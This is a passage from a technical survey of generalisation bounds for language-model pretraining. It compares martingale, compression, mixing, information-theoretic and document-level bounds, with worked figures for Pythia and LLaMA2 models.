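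The reply about entropy rules out memorising tokens, but it does not limit the error on new contexts. A document-level bound would limit that error, because documents are independent, but for LLaMA2-7B, with 1,000 tokens per document, its margin would be about 36 bits, more than twice the loss of random guessing. Testing the finished model on one million new, independent documents gives a margin of only 0.02 bits, because the model is then a single predictor fixed in advance. Such a test measures the model's performance but does not explain why training on a limited amount of text was enough.

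In some applications, seen contexts are close to what matters. Lotfi and colleagues give the example of antibody design, where biologists start from a known amino acid sequence and ask a model which changes to make. They obtained non-vacuous bounds for models trained on antibody sequences instead of text.

### Using the variation of the loss

The Azuma–Hoeffding bound depends on the full range of each token's loss, about 18 bits, although most losses stay much closer to their expected value. Finzi and colleagues use this fact in an inequality whose right-hand side contains only observable quantities.

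Let $X_k$ be the loss on token $k$ and $m_k$ its expectation given the context. Nobody knows $m_k$, so we use a forecast $Y_k$ that depends only on the context. Finzi and colleagues choose the average loss that the model itself expects, calculated from its own probabilities. Suppose that the loss always exceeds the forecast by less than $\Delta$, and let $A_k=(Y_k-X_k)/\Delta$, which is then above $-1$. For any $s$ between 0 and 1,

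$$E[1+sA_k\mid\text{past}]=1+\frac{s(Y_k-m_k)}\Delta\le e^{s(Y_k-m_k)/\Delta}.$$

Dividing $1+sA_k$ by the right-hand side gives a factor with conditional mean at most 1. We multiply these factors over all $n$ tokens, remove them one step at a time as in the martingale proof, and apply Markov's inequality. Taking logarithms and writing $\log(1+x)=x-v(x)$ then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

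$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n(m_k-X_k)\le\frac\Delta s\Big(\mathcal C+\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^nv(sA_k)\Big),\qquad\mathcal C=\frac1n\log\frac1\delta.$$

The forecast $Y_k$ cancels from the left-hand side, so a poor forecast loosens the bound but does not make it false. For the zero-one loss with $Y_k=0$ and $\Delta=1$, this is the empirical bound derived earlier for the no-change rule. Since $v(x)$ is close to $x^2/2$ for small $x$, the sum measures how widely the losses scatter around the forecasts. If the scatter is very small, we can take $s$ close to 1, and the margin is about $\Delta\,\mathcal C$ instead of $\Delta\sqrt{\mathcal C/2}$, a sevenfold reduction when $\mathcal C=0.01$.

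To cover all models and a grid of values of $s$, $\mathcal C$ must include the description length of the model and the logarithm of the grid size. For a model with $p$ parameters of $b$ bits each, it is approximately

$$\mathcal C\approx\frac pn\,b\log2.$$

The final bound on the risk of the smoothed, quantised model is its original training loss plus four terms:

$$\mathcal C\log V+\Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal C}+\sqrt{2\,\mathcal C}+(\hat R_q-\hat R).$$

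The first term is the complexity multiplied by the loss of random guessing. In the second term, $\Sigma$ measures the variation of the loss around its forecasts. The third term accounts for smoothing, and the last is the increase in training loss caused by quantisation.

Finzi and colleagues give a typical example with 20 training tokens per parameter, 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000. Losses are now in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). They round $\mathcal C$ to $1/9$ and take both $\Sigma$ and the quantisation gap to be about 0.1. The four terms are then about 1.2, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.1, so the bound is about 1.8 nats above the training loss, compared with about 3.1 for the Azuma–Hoeffding bound. The training loss is around 2 nats, and random guessing would give a loss of about 11.

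### Why the newer bound improves with scale

Finzi and colleagues tested the bound on Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training text and many intermediate versions of each model are public. For each size, they used the version trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the best ratio for a fixed amount of computation. They quantised the parameters to 4 bits each and estimated the losses from 10,000 tokens, with an allowance for sampling error. They excluded the 12-billion-parameter model because quantisation failed on it, and interpolated the values for the two smallest models.

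The bound fell as the models grew, in parallel with the training loss. The loss variation was well described by

$$\Sigma\approx0.27+8337\,p^{-0.54},$$

which is 0.75 for 70 million parameters and 0.31 for 7 billion. The quantisation gap also shrank.

This bound improves with scale, while the earlier one got worse, because the two comparisons treat the amount of text differently, not because the newer inequality is better. Lotfi and colleagues kept the text fixed at 1.2 trillion tokens, so a model ten times as large had ten times the complexity per token. In the Pythia comparison, the amount of text grows with the model and $\mathcal C$ stays constant. If we apply the newer formula to the LLaMA2 models on Amber, assuming $\Sigma=0.3$, the margin over the quantised model's training loss still grows with the model, from 0.34 bits for 7 billion parameters to 1.9 bits for 70 billion, though both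 margins are much smaller than before.

Most of the Pythia margin also stays constant. With 4 bits per parameter, the complexity and smoothing terms add up to about 2.0 nats at every size. The loss-variation term falls from 0.28 to 0.12 nats between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. The whole bound therefore improves mainly because the training loss falls.

#### Does the information per token fall?

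The margin would shrink substantially if larger models stored less information per training token. Finzi and colleagues estimate this information from the training curve. They treat training as a sender transmitting the text to a receiver who has an identical untrained model. The sender encodes each token with the current model, the receiver decodes it with the same model, and both then train on that token. The total message length is the sum of the losses during training. If both had started with the finished model, the message length would have been the sum of that model's losses on the same text. The difference between the two lengths is an estimate of the information in the model.

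For Pythia, the estimate grows roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, so the information per token falls with scale. The estimate gives worse bounds than quantisation at Pythia's sizes, but the two should cross at around 20 to 30 billion parameters.

These bounds are not proven guarantees, because the calculation subtracts the length of one particular encoding of the text given the finished model. A rigorous upper limit on the model's information would subtract the length of the shortest possible encoding. If a much shorter encoding exists, the calculation underestimates the model's information.

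Finzi and colleagues regard the smoothing term $\sqrt{2\,\mathcal C}$ as pessimistic, and a direct calculation confirms this. With $\alpha=\mathcal C/(1+\mathcal C)$, smoothing costs at most

$$(1+\mathcal C)\log(1+\mathcal C)-\mathcal C\log\mathcal C,$$

which is of order $\mathcal C\log(1/\mathcal C)$ for small $\mathcal C$. They suggest that without the square root, the gap might shrink as fast as $\mathcal C$ itself. The term $\Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal C}$ stands in the way. Text is never fully predictable, and in the Pythia fit $\Sigma$ levels off at 0.27, so this term still shrinks only like $\sqrt{\mathcal C}$.

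### Reaching new sequences

Bounding the risk on new text while still using the token count requires an assumption about dependence within documents. On a page about this research, Yüksel describes the aim as an error bound that decreases with both the number of sequences and their length.

*On the Sample Complexity of Next-Token Prediction* (Yüksel and Flammarion, 2025) studies data from a Markov chain in which each token depends on the previous $k$. It assumes that the model's scores for the possible tokens are bounded and change gradually with the parameters. The in-sample error, measured on the contexts in the training data, decreases at the optimal rate as the number of tokens grows. The out-of-sample error, measured on new sequences, has an additional term that depends on how fast the chain mixes. The martingale and mixing bounds differ in the same way.

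Their rates depend on the complexity of the hypothesis class and need not grow exponentially with $k$. But a table of observed frequencies needs a separate entry for every possible context, which is why the high-order Markov chains did so badly on web text.

#### Mixing within each document

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization Ability of Next-Token-Prediction Pretraining*, analyse multi-layer transformers trained on $N$ independent sequences of $T$ tokens. Each sequence has its own distribution, under which it is stationary and φ-mixing with coefficients that fall exponentially. A document about cooking can therefore stay about cooking, as a sequence of flips in the two-coin example stays with one coin. For a model with $p$ parameters, the excess risk is of order

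$$\sqrt{\frac p{NT}}+\sqrt{\frac{C_\varphi}T},$$

up to logarithmic factors, plus a term for how much the sequences' distributions differ. The constant $C_\varphi$ depends on the mixing coefficients.

The first term depends on the total number of tokens, but the second does not shrink as the number of sequences grows. Li and colleagues conclude that good generalisation needs both many sequences and long ones, but an upper bound cannot show this. For a finite class the conclusion is false, because each independent sequence can be treated as one i.i.d. example, so the margin goes to zero as the number of sequences grows, whatever their length.

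The term for differing distributions also loosens the bound. It is four times the discrepancy between the sequences' distributions, multiplied by the largest possible loss. At a discrepancy of 1/4, this term alone equals the largest possible loss, so the bound is vacuous.

The experiments used nine small models, with 2 million to 310 million parameters, trained on Chinese text. More training sequences and larger models both lowered the test loss. Training on longer sequences lowered perplexity on tests with up to 512 tokens, from about 316,000 for a model trained on 64 tokens at a time to 1.49 for one trained on 512. The model trained on 64 tokens had a perplexity of 1.10 on 64-token tests, but it failed on lengths absent from its training. The theorem does not cover this change of distribution. The lowest perplexity on the 512-token tests was 1.05, an average loss of 0.07 bits per token,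 which is implausibly low for ordinary prose and makes the results hard to interpret. Li and colleagues did not compute the bound for any of the models.

#### Information and context length

*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran, 2026) measures complexity by the mutual information $I(S;W)$ between the training data $S$ and the learned parameters $W$, which is how much can be learned about $S$ from $W$. It is zero if the training algorithm ignores the data, and at most $c\log2$ if the parameters fit into a file of $c$ bits. The same number $c\log2$ appears in the compression bounds.

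The data are $N$ independent sequences of $T$ tokens from a Markov process with finite memory, which need not belong to the class of models. The model reads the last $\rho$ tokens, and its score for each token lies between $-B$ and $B$. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the average gap between the loss on new sequences and the training loss is at most

$$\big(2B(1+2\rho)+\log V\big)\sqrt{\frac{\tau\,I(S;W)}{2NT}}.$$

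Here $\tau$ comes from the mixing time of the process. It is 4 for independent tokens and about 59 for the two-state chain.

The bound depends on the context length because one token affects several losses. Changing a token changes the loss on that token by at most $2B+\log V$. It can also change each of the next $\rho$ losses by up to $4B$, because the token is part of the context for those predictions. Adding these effects gives the factor in front of the square root. A McDiarmid-type inequality for Markov chains then limits how far the average loss deviates from its expectation.

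A refined version removes $\rho$ from this factor by treating the last $\rho$ tokens as the state of the chain. Then $\tau$ must describe how fast the influence of the whole context fades. Two contexts fewer than $\rho$ steps apart share at least one token, so the new $\tau$ is at least $4\rho$. A longer context therefore still widens the margin, by a factor of at least $\sqrt\rho$ instead of $\rho$.

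The refined margin is too large to be informative for a real language model. If we use the file size of LLaMA2-7B as the mutual information, with Amber's 1.2 trillion tokens and a context of 4,096 tokens, the margin is at least 100 nats per token, even with the fastest possible mixing and $B=1$. Random guessing has a loss of only about 10 nats per token. The true mutual information may be much smaller than the file size, but it would have to be about a hundred times smaller for the margin to fall to the loss of random guessing.

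If the parameters are real numbers and training is deterministic, the mutual information can be infinite. To handle this case, Kavian and colleagues replace the model with a less precise one whose generalisation gap is nearly the same, and count only the information in the replacement. For a simple attention layer, the component transformers use to combine information from earlier tokens, this gives an explicit bound that grows like $\rho^2$. The bound uses a margin loss, which counts how often the correct token's score fails to exceed every other token's score by a set amount.

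They also trained models with contexts of 2 to 128 tokens on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. As the context grew, training and test losses both fell over most of the range, but the training loss fell more, so the gap widened. On ETTh2, hourly temperature readings from an electrical transformer, the test loss fell from about 0.82 nats with 2 readings to 0.73 with 32, then rose slightly. The gap increased from about 0.07 to 0.17. A separate analysis showed no reliable benefit from readings more than about 24 hours old.

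Kavian and colleagues present these experiments as a check on the direction of the effect, not on the bound's numerical value. On ETTh2, the gap grew about 2.4-fold while the context length grew 64-fold, a far weaker dependence than in the bound. One would also expect the gap to widen for any model that gets more inputs to fit.

### Treating documents as the examples

Two other papers from 2026 avoid mixing assumptions by counting only independent documents. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, score a transformer only on the last token of each training document, with the rest of the document as the input. The training examples are then i.i.d., and the bound covers new documents.

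In their model of text, the probability of the next token depends on two functions of the last few tokens. One describes general features of the language and is the same everywhere. The other describes the subject of the document, and each document draws its own. For $N$ documents of length $T$ and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the excess risk is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

$$\frac VN+N^{-a}+T^{-b}+V^{-c}.$$

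The terms with $N$ account for the error in learning the vocabulary and the language function from many documents, and the term with $T$ accounts for the error in inferring the subject from the current document. Longer documents reduce this second error, even though the loss covers only one token in each, because the transformer's attention layers can average over similar passages earlier in the document. The last term arises because the vocabulary is a finite set of points.

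The exponents can be very small. For a subject function of two tokens, each represented by ten numbers, $b$ is at most 0.1, so halving the corresponding term requires documents at least 1,024 times as long. Kong and colleagues also say that their model is a starting point for theory and not a way to generate text. In real language, most tokens are nearly impossible after a given context, and the model cannot reproduce this.

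*Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* (2026) uses the losses on all tokens, but its sample size is the number of independent sequences, $N$. Its bound does not depend on sequence length, which can be unlimited, and allows any dependence within a sequence. The target's conditional mean must follow a sufficiently regular rule. The statistical part of the bound is of order $(p\log N)/N$ when the number of parameters $p$ is no larger than a power of $N$. The bound is therefore useful only when there are many more sequences than parameters, whereas language models have more parameters than sequences.

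### Newer models

The largest model for which any of these papers computes a bound is LLaMA2-70B, released in 2023. The papers from 2025 and 2026 give rates or results for small models, but no numerical guarantee for a large model released after LLaMA2-70B. Limited access is part of the obstacle, because the calculation needs the model's compressed size and its losses on a suitable body of text. Finzi and colleagues' estimate from training curves also needs the training record.

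The token-level formula gives tighter bounds for relatively small models trained on much more than 20 tokens per parameter, as has recently become common. Such a model might have 8 billion parameters stored in 4 bits each, a vocabulary of 128,000 and 15 trillion training tokens. If its loss variation is 0.3, as for the larger Pythia models, the first three terms of the newer bound add up to 0.08 nats. Apart from the quantisation gap, the bound would then almost equal the training loss, but it would apply only to contexts in the training text.
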